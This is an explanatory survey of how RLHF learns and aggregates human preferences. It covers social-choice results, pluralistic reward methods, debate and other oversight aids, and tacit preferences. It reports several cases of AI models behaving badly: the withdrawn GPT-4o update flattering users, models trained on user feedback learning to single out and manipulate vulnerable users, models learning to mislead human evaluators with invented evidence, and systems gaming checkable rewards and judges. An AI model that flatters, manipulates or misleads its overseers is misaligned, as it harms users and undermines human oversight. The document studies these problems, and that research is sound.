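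*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that tests measuring how often a model changes its answer conflate how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a claim lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 1. A model that started with log-odds of 0.5 changes its answer, while one that started at 3 does not, although the claim moved both equally. Post-training changes firmness far more than it changes the effect of the claim, so a lower rate of changed answers may mean only that a model has become more confident. Researchers can separate the two by recording the model's answer probabilities before and after the user makes the claim.

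#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Training directly on users' approval can lead to sycophancy, as OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows. On April 25 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

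OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The usual safeguards did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results. The live test had the same flaw as the new reward, because both measured whether users liked the answers.

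This account comes from OpenAI itself, which did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. It establishes that the update was sycophantic and that user ratings were part of its training, but not how much of the sycophancy came from those ratings.

### Systems that change what people want

Flattery exploits preferences that people already have. A system that talks to the same people repeatedly can also change their preferences, and the training objective does not penalize changes that make those preferences easier to satisfy.

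Suppose a reader rates calm articles 6 and angry articles 4, but after a month of angry articles rates calm ones 3 and angry ones 9. If the reader gives one rating a month, a service that shows only calm articles collects 12 ratings of 6 over a year, for a total of 72. A service that shows only angry articles collects one rating of 4 and eleven of 9, for a total of 103. A system trained to maximize the year's ratings will therefore show only angry articles. By the reader's original preferences, the calm year was worth 72 and the angry year 48, but by the later preferences they were worth 36 and 108. More accurate estimates of the reader's preferences would not settle which year was better, because each comparison is correct for the preferences it uses.

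Whether training rewards a system for changing a user's preferences depends on the period over which reward is summed. In the contextual bandit setting that many RLHF methods use, an answer earns no reward for making the user easier to please next week, though preferences may still shift as a side effect. The incentive appears when a developer trains on the total reward from a long conversation or a month of use. Developers may have good reasons to do that, since some benefits of an assistant take weeks to appear.

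*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) proposed predicting how a recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. The method compares the predicted change with a baseline, such as how preferences would develop without the recommender's influence, and penalizes departures from that baseline. This worked in simulations, but someone still has to choose the baseline. A rule that penalized every change would count a teacher's influence on what students value as harm.

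In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. An average over all users would barely show such behaviour. Because the researchers wrote the vulnerabilities into the simulated users, the experiment shows that models can learn to find such people but doesn't show how many there are.

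An experiment could measure a system's influence on users' preferences separately from their satisfaction. Researchers would ask people what they value, randomly assign them to use the trained policy or the reference policy for some weeks, and then ask again. A difference between the groups would be the effect of training. To judge whether the change was welcome, researchers could describe it to people who had used neither policy and ask whether they would want it for themselves.

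## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Suppose a system has to give everyone the same answer, either A or B. Sixty percent of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. If everyone always picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons and a Bradley-Terry model scores A 0.41 higher than B. If people choose with logistic noise, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time. A then wins about 44% of comparisons, and the model scores B 0.24 higher than A.

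People's utilities are the same in both cases, and only the noise in their choices differs. The noise carries some information about how strongly people feel, because members of the first group, who care less, sometimes pick B, but most of that information is lost. B's average utility is 1.4 higher than A's, about six times the difference between the fitted scores, and adding raters would not remove this discrepancy. Asking people the same question twice can separate errors from disagreement, but the developer still has to decide how to combine the answers.

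### The voting rule behind a single score

The Borda count is a voting rule. For preference data, an option's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another option, averaged over the other options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by Borda count when data are unlimited, every pair is equally common and each option can take any score. The same reasoning explains why the model ranks players by total wins in Zermelo's balanced tournaments.

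With three or more options, the Borda count can rank one option above another that most raters prefer. Suppose that three of five raters rank the options A, B, C, the other two rank them B, C, A, and none of them makes errors. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so its count is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 70%. The fitted model ranks B first and predicts that A would win 42% of comparisons with B, although the true figure is 60%.

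That may be a reasonable result, since everyone ranks B first or second and two people rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly opposes. It also reports the classic criticism that such a rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The result also depends on which options are in the data. A leads B by 60% to 40% without C, but B leads by 85% to 60% when the data include three near-identical versions of C. Language models often word the same answer in several ways, so this can happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives an answer less weight when many other answers are similar to it, though someone has to decide what counts as similar.

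Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. The two rankings can differ when an option matters a great deal to a few people. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of 10 for the 20% of users who need it and -1 for everyone else, because it wastes their time. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it.

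The same thing happens when one dataset mixes different instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of jailbreaks. The model trained on harmlessness did so for 4%, and the combined model for 25%.

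Their alternative estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Ranking answers by the low end of their range penalizes answers that raters with different aims would score very differently. The better of two versions reduced the failure rate to 13%, but it also reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. These figures describe how reward models score answers, and the researchers did not test chatbots trained with those models.

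### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet all the conditions in this table, though each is reasonable. His theorem applies when there are three or more options and any finite number of people above one. Any rule that meets the first four conditions is a dictatorship, meaning that one person's strict preferences always become the group's. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) also discusses these conditions.

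| Condition | Does a fitted Bradley-Terry score meet it? |
|---|---|
| The rule accepts every possible set of individual rankings | Yes, if training penalizes very large scores |
| The group ranking is complete and transitive | Yes, because scores are numbers |
| If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group | Yes, if every option has its own score and all pairs are equally common |
| The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B | No |
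| There is no dictator | Yes, if several people's answers count |

The fourth condition is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Luce's axiom, which concerns the odds of a choice. The example of the five raters shows how Bradley-Terry training violates the fourth condition. If the two raters who rank the options B, C, A switch to B, A, C, every rater still ranks A and B in the same order as before. Yet A's Borda count rises from 60% to 80%, and A overtakes B.

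Arrow's theorem does not prove that RLHF must fail. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) points out that the theorem's conditions don't transfer directly, because Arrow combined rankings while RLHF fits continuous scores to probabilistic choices. If people's utilities could be observed on a common scale, averaging them would escape the theorem, but comparisons supply only part of that information.

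### The incentive to answer strategically

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem in the 1970s. It applies to deterministic rules that pick one winner for every possible set of individual rankings, when at least three options can win. If nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking, such a rule is a dictatorship.

A system that always gives the highest-scoring answer is such a rule and has no dictator, so raters must sometimes be able to get a result they prefer by lying. In the example, suppose the two raters' true ranking is B, A, C. If they answer honestly, A wins, but if they pretend to prefer C to A, their first choice, B, wins.

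To do this reliably, a rater has to know roughly how others will answer and get the right pairs to judge. One paid rater among thousands has little influence or reason to try, but a coordinated group of users who rate answers inside a product has more of both. In experiments by Treiman and others, people changed their answers when they expected to train a system, but this doesn't show that people try to outvote one another.

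One defence against people exaggerating their preferences is to use the median instead of the mean. Suppose three people's ideal answers are 100, 200 and 600 words long. The mean is 300, and the third person can raise it to 400 by claiming to want 900. The median stays at 200. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Median-of-MLEs, a method by Kleine Buening and others that applies the median to estimates from noisy comparisons and is approximately immune to manipulation. However, the median doesn't reflect how much the third person would benefit from a longer answer.

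Another defence is a random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives the answer they like best. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when it decides the result. The theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only deterministic rules. But a system that settles safety questions this way will sometimes act on very bad wishes.

### When training reverses a unanimous preference

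Because a reward model computes the scores of all answers from the same weights, it can violate even the condition about unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear reward models trained with a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate two conditions. Pareto optimality requires an option that everyone prefers to another to score higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires training to find a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and the reward model can represent it. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say that the result holds after a correction.

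Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, illustrate the problem with only one rater. Suppose the rater gives accuracy a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0.5, and the squares of the model's two weights must sum to 1. Answer A has one unit more detail than B. Answer C has 0.1 units less detail than B but 0.1 units more accuracy, so the rater prefers C to B. The comparisons with A involve much larger differences, so fitting them well does most to reduce the training loss. Training therefore gives detail a weight of about 1.00 and accuracy a weight of about 0.06, and the model ranks B above C.

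With several raters, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary. When people disagree about a pair, a large difference in scores produces a high loss on the judgments that go the other way, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can persist with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. For linear models, they recover Pareto optimality in an idealized dataset whose comparisons have equal lengths and cover all directions in feature space evenly, but majority consistency can fail even there.

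Thousands of raters will rarely all prefer the same answer, so the direct harm is probably small. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. A model could then give the higher score to the answer that is worse by every principle.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, trying first the options that win the most majority contests. It accepts only rankings that a linear model can represent and that respect unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues instead penalize a linear model for the majority and unanimous preferences it gets wrong. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset that records each rater's labels separately, the penalty reduced violations by 16% compared with a linear Bradley-Terry model.

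*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Xiao and others showed that RLHF does respect majorities if a single person labels each comparison, as in many datasets. But a single label cannot show whether people disagree about that pair, and it may come from someone in the minority.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far RLHF can fall short of the best average utility. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the logistic formula with the same reliability λ (which they call β).

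Some loss is unavoidable. Let λ be 5, and suppose 20% of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.20, and that of every other option is 0.08. But every option wins about half of its comparisons with any other, so single comparisons from anonymous people can't distinguish A from the rest. If there are many options, any method that relies on these comparisons will almost always pick a worse one and lose a factor of 2.5 in average utility.

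The exact lower limit on distortion is

(λ/2) × (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

or 2.53 for λ = 5 and 5.0 for λ = 10. The limit gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their errors are what reveals how strongly they feel.

Without a limit on KL divergence, RLHF has a distortion somewhere between this value and its square, which is 6.4 for λ = 5. With a limit, the distortion can be much larger. Suppose 97% of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, and the other 3% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. B beats C in 3.6% of comparisons, and A beats C in 3.2%, so if nearly all comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. If the starting policy almost never produces C and the KL limit keeps it that way, the trained policy will produce B. B's average utility is 0.03, and A's is 0.19. In a similar example with λ = 10, the gap is a factor of about 600.

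DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half the time on average against any other permitted policy, always achieves the lower limit. If A, B and C form a symmetrical cycle, it produces each one a third of the time. But it does not protect minorities in general. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that if one answer beats every other by a majority, the unpenalized version always produces that answer.

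These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not measure the loss in a deployed system. The example with C needs a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the policy writes. When the two match, nobody has proved how bad RLHF can get. A developer can avoid the most extreme cases by collecting comparisons of the policy's own answers.

### Who supplies the answers

A different sample of raters can reverse a ranking even if the rule stays the same. In the opening example with noisy choices, A would overtake B if the first group made up more than 68% of raters instead of 60%. Gârbacea argues that existing datasets come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which majority voting among raters under-represented some sociodemographic groups.

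Weighting can correct a known imbalance. If a group makes up 40% of users but 20% of raters, its answers should get a weight of 2 and everyone else's a weight of 0.75. This reduces precision, and in this example 1,000 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 800 unweighted ones. Weights can't help a group that has no raters. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues add in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

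PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and others released in 2024, lets researchers study such differences. Its participants completed a survey about themselves and their views on how language models should behave, then rated the models' answers in 8,011 live conversations. The dataset links each rating to the participant's profile and includes samples designed to represent the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Estimates for most other countries are less precise. The 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points for a national share near 50%.

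Community Alignment, a dataset from 2025, covers only five countries but in more depth, with almost 200,000 comparisons. For the methods below, it matters whether a dataset records which answers came from the same person, because otherwise researchers can't fit personal models or look for clusters of like-minded raters.

### Methods that preserve disagreement

The table compares five alternatives to a single score for everyone.

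| Response | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of reward models | Fit one reward model to each cluster of raters | Proofs that clusters can be recovered under certain assumptions |
| Personal reward models | Adjust a shared model to each user | Gains of 15% to 30% on one benchmark |
| Worst-off-group objective | Maximize the lowest average reward of any group | Reported gains for minority groups |
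| Pairwise-calibrated rewards | Fit several reward models whose votes match the raters' split | Proofs, and better calibration than one fixed ranking |
| Public deliberation | People discuss or vote on principles for the system | Used to write principles, without formal guarantees |

Fitting a mixture requires more than one answer from each rater, because with single answers, general indifference looks the same as an even split between strong opinions. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of preferences if utilities are linear in known features and some further conditions hold. These results are consistent with the earlier proposition that pairwise comparisons alone are insufficient, because they also use information about which comparisons came from the same person. Response times may also help, since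 people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly.

A model of one person's preferences has little data to learn from. Ten comparisons between evenly matched answers leave a standard error of at least 0.63 on the difference in utility between two answers, which is too large to be useful. Most methods therefore assume that everyone's reward is a different weighting of a few shared components, and estimate only the weights for each user. A simpler method puts the user's stated preferences and past conversations into the prompt. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalized systems on LaMP, a benchmark for personalization, but better performance on its tasks does not establish that users are better off.

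Unlike the others, a personal model gives users no reason to misreport their answers to outvote other people, as long as each user's answers affect only their own system.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and others proposed in 2024, trains a policy to maximize the reward of the group that does worst. They reported better results for minority groups without a loss for majority groups. The method's success depends on how the developer divides users into groups. Low-income students benefit if they count as a group, but not if the groups are countries.

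#### Pairwise-calibrated rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and their co-authors fit a small set of weighted reward models without using groups. For each pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score the first higher should match the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer a direct answer, models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. The researchers then train a separate policy with each reward model.

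A few reward models are enough to keep the error small. If one picks k raters at random and uses their true reward functions, the average squared error is at most 1/(4k), so with 25 reward functions the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers add reward models one at a time, training each on the remaining error.

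In experiments, these sets were better calibrated than the best possible single ranking, but that ranking is easy to beat because it always predicts 100% or 0%. A single Bradley-Terry score can also predict that 60% of people will prefer an answer. The stronger argument for a set of models is that optimizing one score tends to make a policy give the answer preferred by 60% almost every time, while separate policies preserve both answers.

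The developer can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random for each request. The developer can't tell from the data whether the individual models correspond to real groups of people.

#### Deliberation

Comparisons record what people want before they have heard anyone else's reasons. Deliberation can change those views or lead to a compromise that nobody had proposed. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang and others, 2024) used public input to write the principles that guide a model's training. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that this process offers no formal guarantees, and suggests choosing the principles through an election with several winners. Such an election could guarantee that some of the principles chosen are ones a sizeable minority wants. People would still disagree about how to apply a principle such as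 "be helpful" to a particular answer.

### Whom should the system serve?

Even with perfect knowledge of everyone's utilities, a developer has to choose an objective. The table applies five objectives to the opening example.

| Objective | How often the system gives A | First group's utility (60%) | Second group's utility (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Always | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
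| Average utility | Never | 0 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Worst-off group | 83% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Match the split in preferences | 60% | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| Each user | Always to the first group, never to the second | 1 | 5 | 2.60 |

The best argument for the average is that it reflects how much people care. Someone who did not know which group they would belong to would have an expected utility of 2.00 under the average and only 0.60 under majority rule. But averaging requires a common scale for everyone's utilities. If researchers rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, A's average becomes 0.6 and B's 0.4, so the average favours A, the majority's choice. Researchers can't tell from comparisons which scale is right, because a very careful rater's choices can look like those of a rater with very strong feelings.

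Majority rule doesn't need such a scale, and with two options nobody can gain by exaggerating. It is easiest to defend when a decision must be the same for everyone, such as whether a public service's chatbot should answer a certain kind of question, and harder to defend when the same people keep losing. Gârbacea points out that someone can be in the minority on formality, detail and style all at once. If each of three such questions splits 60 to 40 independently, only 22% of people get what they want on all three, and with ten questions fewer than 1% get what they want on all of them.

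The case for favouring the worst-off group is strongest when basic interests are at stake. A student who never hears about a grant may miss college, while the others lose a few seconds reading about it. But in the table, the same objective gives people who value B at 5 the answer they don't want 83% of the time, because the first group gains so little from its favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

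Serving each user's own preferences gives the highest average and, in this example, leaves nobody worse off than under any other objective. Gârbacea makes this argument for differences in style and expertise. If one user wants a short definition and another wants a worked example, neither loses anything when the other gets their wish. For such questions, there seems to be little reason for a developer who can personalize to impose a compromise.

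The argument fails when an answer affects other people, as advice on how to harass a neighbour would. Both Gârbacea and the survey by Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that personalization may also reinforce a user's existing views. Gârbacea therefore proposes personalizing only within safety constraints that are the same for everyone. People who disagree about those constraints still need a rule for combining their preferences.

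## Tasks that people find hard to judge or to put into words

Methods for learning and combining preferences assume that a person's choice carries information about which answer is better, but on hard tasks it may not. For example, a rater may be unable to tell which of two long proofs is correct. Raters may also be unable to explain a choice, even when they know at once which of two short stories is more gripping and other readers agree.

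These difficulties need different remedies. The person judging proofs needs help, or a program that checks every step. The person judging stories can already give useful comparisons, and problems arise only when a developer replaces those comparisons with written criteria. Some tasks are difficult in both ways. For example, the reviewers of a research paper may miss a statistical error and also sense that the paper is important without being able to say why.

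### Approval without correctness

If raters miss some errors, training on their approval favours answers whose errors are hard to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two seven-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the first with reward models fitted to human judgements. They had too few human judgements of programs to do the same for the second, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

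People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program. Approval of the answers rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on which of two reward models was used, and approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models used on passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Their overall error rate on that task rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than random guessing.

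The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write less readable programs with fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. People also became more confident in their wrong approvals. The confidence figures are only rough, because the payment scheme discouraged people from reporting 50% confidence.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can raise approval without making answers more correct, even without any intention to deceive, and that a rising approval rate is poor evidence of progress on such tasks. It doesn't show how often current systems mislead people, because these models are small and old by the standards of 2026 and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

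### Ways to help the judge

Scalable oversight covers several methods for helping people judge such work. The simplest is an AI-written critique. One model writes an answer, another lists the answer's possible faults and where they occur, and the rater checks each one before judging the answer. This helps when confirming a fault is easier than finding it. For example, a rater who would never notice a mistake in a 300-line program may be able to check it in a minute if the critique points to line 212.

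*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented problems. Suppose that 20% of programs have a bug, and that a critic objects to 80% of the faulty programs and 30% of the sound ones. Only 40% of the programs it objects to would have a bug, so a rater who trusted every objection would reject more sound programs than faulty ones.

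In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend opposing answers and attack each other's claims over several rounds. A judge reads the exchange and picks an answer, and in training the debater who defended that answer receives the reward. The hope is that a false answer has to rest on a false claim, and that an equally capable opponent will find it. The judge of a 200-step proof would then have to check only the disputed step. The method fails if a dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that its opponent can't find the error, or if the judge finds the false side more persuasive.

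Recursive reward modelling uses each trained assistant to help people judge a harder task. Suppose developers want a system that writes novels. Raters can judge a summary of one chapter, so the developers first train a summarizer on those judgements. Using its summaries, raters can judge whether a plot holds together, and the developers train a reward model for plots on these new judgements. That model helps raters judge whole novels. Mistakes accumulate across stages. If each stage is sound 95% of the time, given that the earlier stages were sound, five stages are all sound only 77% of the time.

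None of these methods solves the problem of a widening gap in strength between judge and system. A 2025 study cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared four oversight games, including debate. Debate succeeded most often at a given difference in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Experiments with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Some read a debate, and others read a single adviser's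 arguments. The adviser defended the true statement in half the cases. The table shows the share of correct choices, with p-values corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Help | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
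| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The gain from debate is encouraging but uncertain. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, so the 95% interval for its final accuracy is about 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, with an interval from about −6 to 24. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people revise false beliefs after a debate than that debate works better than a single adviser.

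Votes did better than individuals, but the researchers calculated the votes by regrouping judgements they had already collected. Discussing the question after reading a debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Among people who had read a debate, either alone or before a group discussion, 75% of those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% overall. A developer could keep only the confident judgements, but would lose almost three quarters of the data. The filter might also stop working once a system had trained on the judgements that passed it, since training the system in the experiment by Wen and colleagues made people confidently wrong.

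AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). GPT-5.2 was more accurate before reading a debate than people were after reading one. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because the researchers had balanced the human groups to include many people with false beliefs.

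#### The importance of the comparison

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier experiments in which debate beat a single adviser used an adviser that was wrong half the time. Trusting such an adviser is no better than guessing, so it is easy to beat. A real assistant is usually right. If it is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 90% of the time, and debate has to improve on that.

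Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used the harder comparison. They told people that the model was correct most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy on the questions it got wrong but gave no overall advantage. Because the model got only a quarter of the questions wrong, a 5-point drop in accuracy on the rest would be enough to cancel out a 15-point gain on those.

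In their second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by researching them online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Raters who can look things up may still not look for evidence against the answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model outperformed either people or the model alone. Part of the gain probably came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the others. Together they score 85%, even if the person catches none of the model's errors. This advantage shrinks as models become able to answer all the questions that the person can.

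According to the review by Carro and colleagues, debate helped in earlier experiments when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without such an advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. They also cite the first evidence, from 2026, that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard AI feedback. In another 2026 experiment, debate training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

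### What developers use in place of human comparisons

Developers can also have a language model do most of the judging instead of helping people do it. In this approach, called AI feedback, the model compares the answers. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, guides the model with principles written by people. The model criticizes its own drafts using a principle, rewrites them, and is trained on the rewritten versions. It then uses a principle to pick the better of two answers. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning, as they would with human choices.

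AI labels are cheap, but a million labels from one model are like a million answers from one rater. If the model departs from average opinion as much as a typical rater does, with a correlation of 0.1 between its choices, all its labels together provide about as much evidence of what people prefer as 10 independent human comparisons. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, also warns that feedback from models can be biased or drift from what people want.

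A rubric breaks a judgement into separate criteria. For a medical answer, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, 4 for a correct dose and 1 for plain language. A model scores the answer on each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. Developers can see why an answer scored well, which a single reward score doesn't show. But an answer that meets the first two criteria in a cold and frightening tone still scores 9 or 10 out of 10, because the rubric has no criterion for kindness. The weights are also value judgements, and the usual check is whether they predict people's choices.

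Verifiable rewards come from a program, which might compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, run unit tests on code, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. The survey describes these signals as low in noise but limited to tasks whose correctness can be checked externally. They can also take a lot of work to prepare. For the programming problems Wen and colleagues used, people had written an average of 34 tests each. Checking the final answer also doesn't show a system which step went wrong. The survey cites work in which feedback on individual reasoning steps improved generalization, but someone or something then has to judge every step.

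| Signal | What it needs | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback with principles | Written principles and a capable judge model | Computing, and checks against human judgement | Errors and biases that the judge model shares with the system |
| Rubric scored by a model | Criteria and weights for each kind of task | Expert time to write and revise them | Qualities that nobody listed |
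| Verifiable reward | A reference answer, test or formal statement | Building the tests, and running them | Everything the program doesn't check, such as clarity |

Systems learn to game checkable rewards too, by satisfying the check without doing the intended task.

### Preferences that resist being written down

Principles, rubrics and programs require someone to state what makes an answer good. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's preference such statements leave out. Their dataset covers 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements in seven domains: mathematics, software, law and policy, academic research, journalism, creative writing and humor. It defines 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which papers a conference accepts, which stories readers vote for, and which code changes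 a project adopts.

The researchers used decisions that editors, reviewers, moderators and readers had already made for their own purposes, rather than asking raters to compare anything. These judgements avoid the effects of an artificial question or interface, but they depend on what people happened to see and when.

#### Programs, rubrics and text

For each task, the study compares three kinds of model. The first uses only programs that measure properties of a text. The second adds rubric criteria, each of which a language model marks as met, partly met or not met. To find criteria, the researchers showed language models successful and unsuccessful texts and had them propose what might explain the difference. The third is an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained directly on the texts and the decisions, much like a reward model, so it can learn patterns that nobody has described.

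The researchers score each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing scores 0.5. For votes on short stories on Reddit, programs score 0.609, programs and rubrics together score 0.665, and the model trained on the text scores 0.792. The stated criteria, meaning the programs and rubrics together, therefore beat guessing by 0.165, while the text model beats it by 0.292. The stated criteria recover 57% of the preference that the text model can predict, and the remaining 43% is the articulability gap.

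The next table shows the average gap for 19 tasks whose texts the researchers held locally, and the range across the 28 of 42 tasks that have an estimate. Both are calculated from the study's scores.

| Domain | Average gap | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research | 39% | 36–42% |
| Creative writing | 39% | 0–73% |
| Humor | 15% | 4–32% |
| Software | 14% | 0–28% |
| Law and policy | 14% | 12–15% |
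| Mathematics | 12% | 5–26% |
| Journalism | 11% | 5–32% |

The ranges are wide, so the averages are a poor guide to any single task. The 73% comes from moderators' decisions to remove posts in four communities, where one set of criteria had to cover different local rules. Programs and rubrics together scored 0.61 across the four communities but 0.84 within the one about books. Some of what seems impossible to put into words in the pooled data is therefore disagreement between communities, and each community may be able to state its own rules.

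Gaps were smallest when experts picked a few winners and largest when crowds voted. They also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement (rank correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by belonging to a group. Two annotators examined texts that the text model had rated much higher than the rubrics had, and they often mentioned clarity, surprise and novelty. It is hard to write a rule that detects these qualities, even though people can name them easily.

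#### How far the gaps can be trusted

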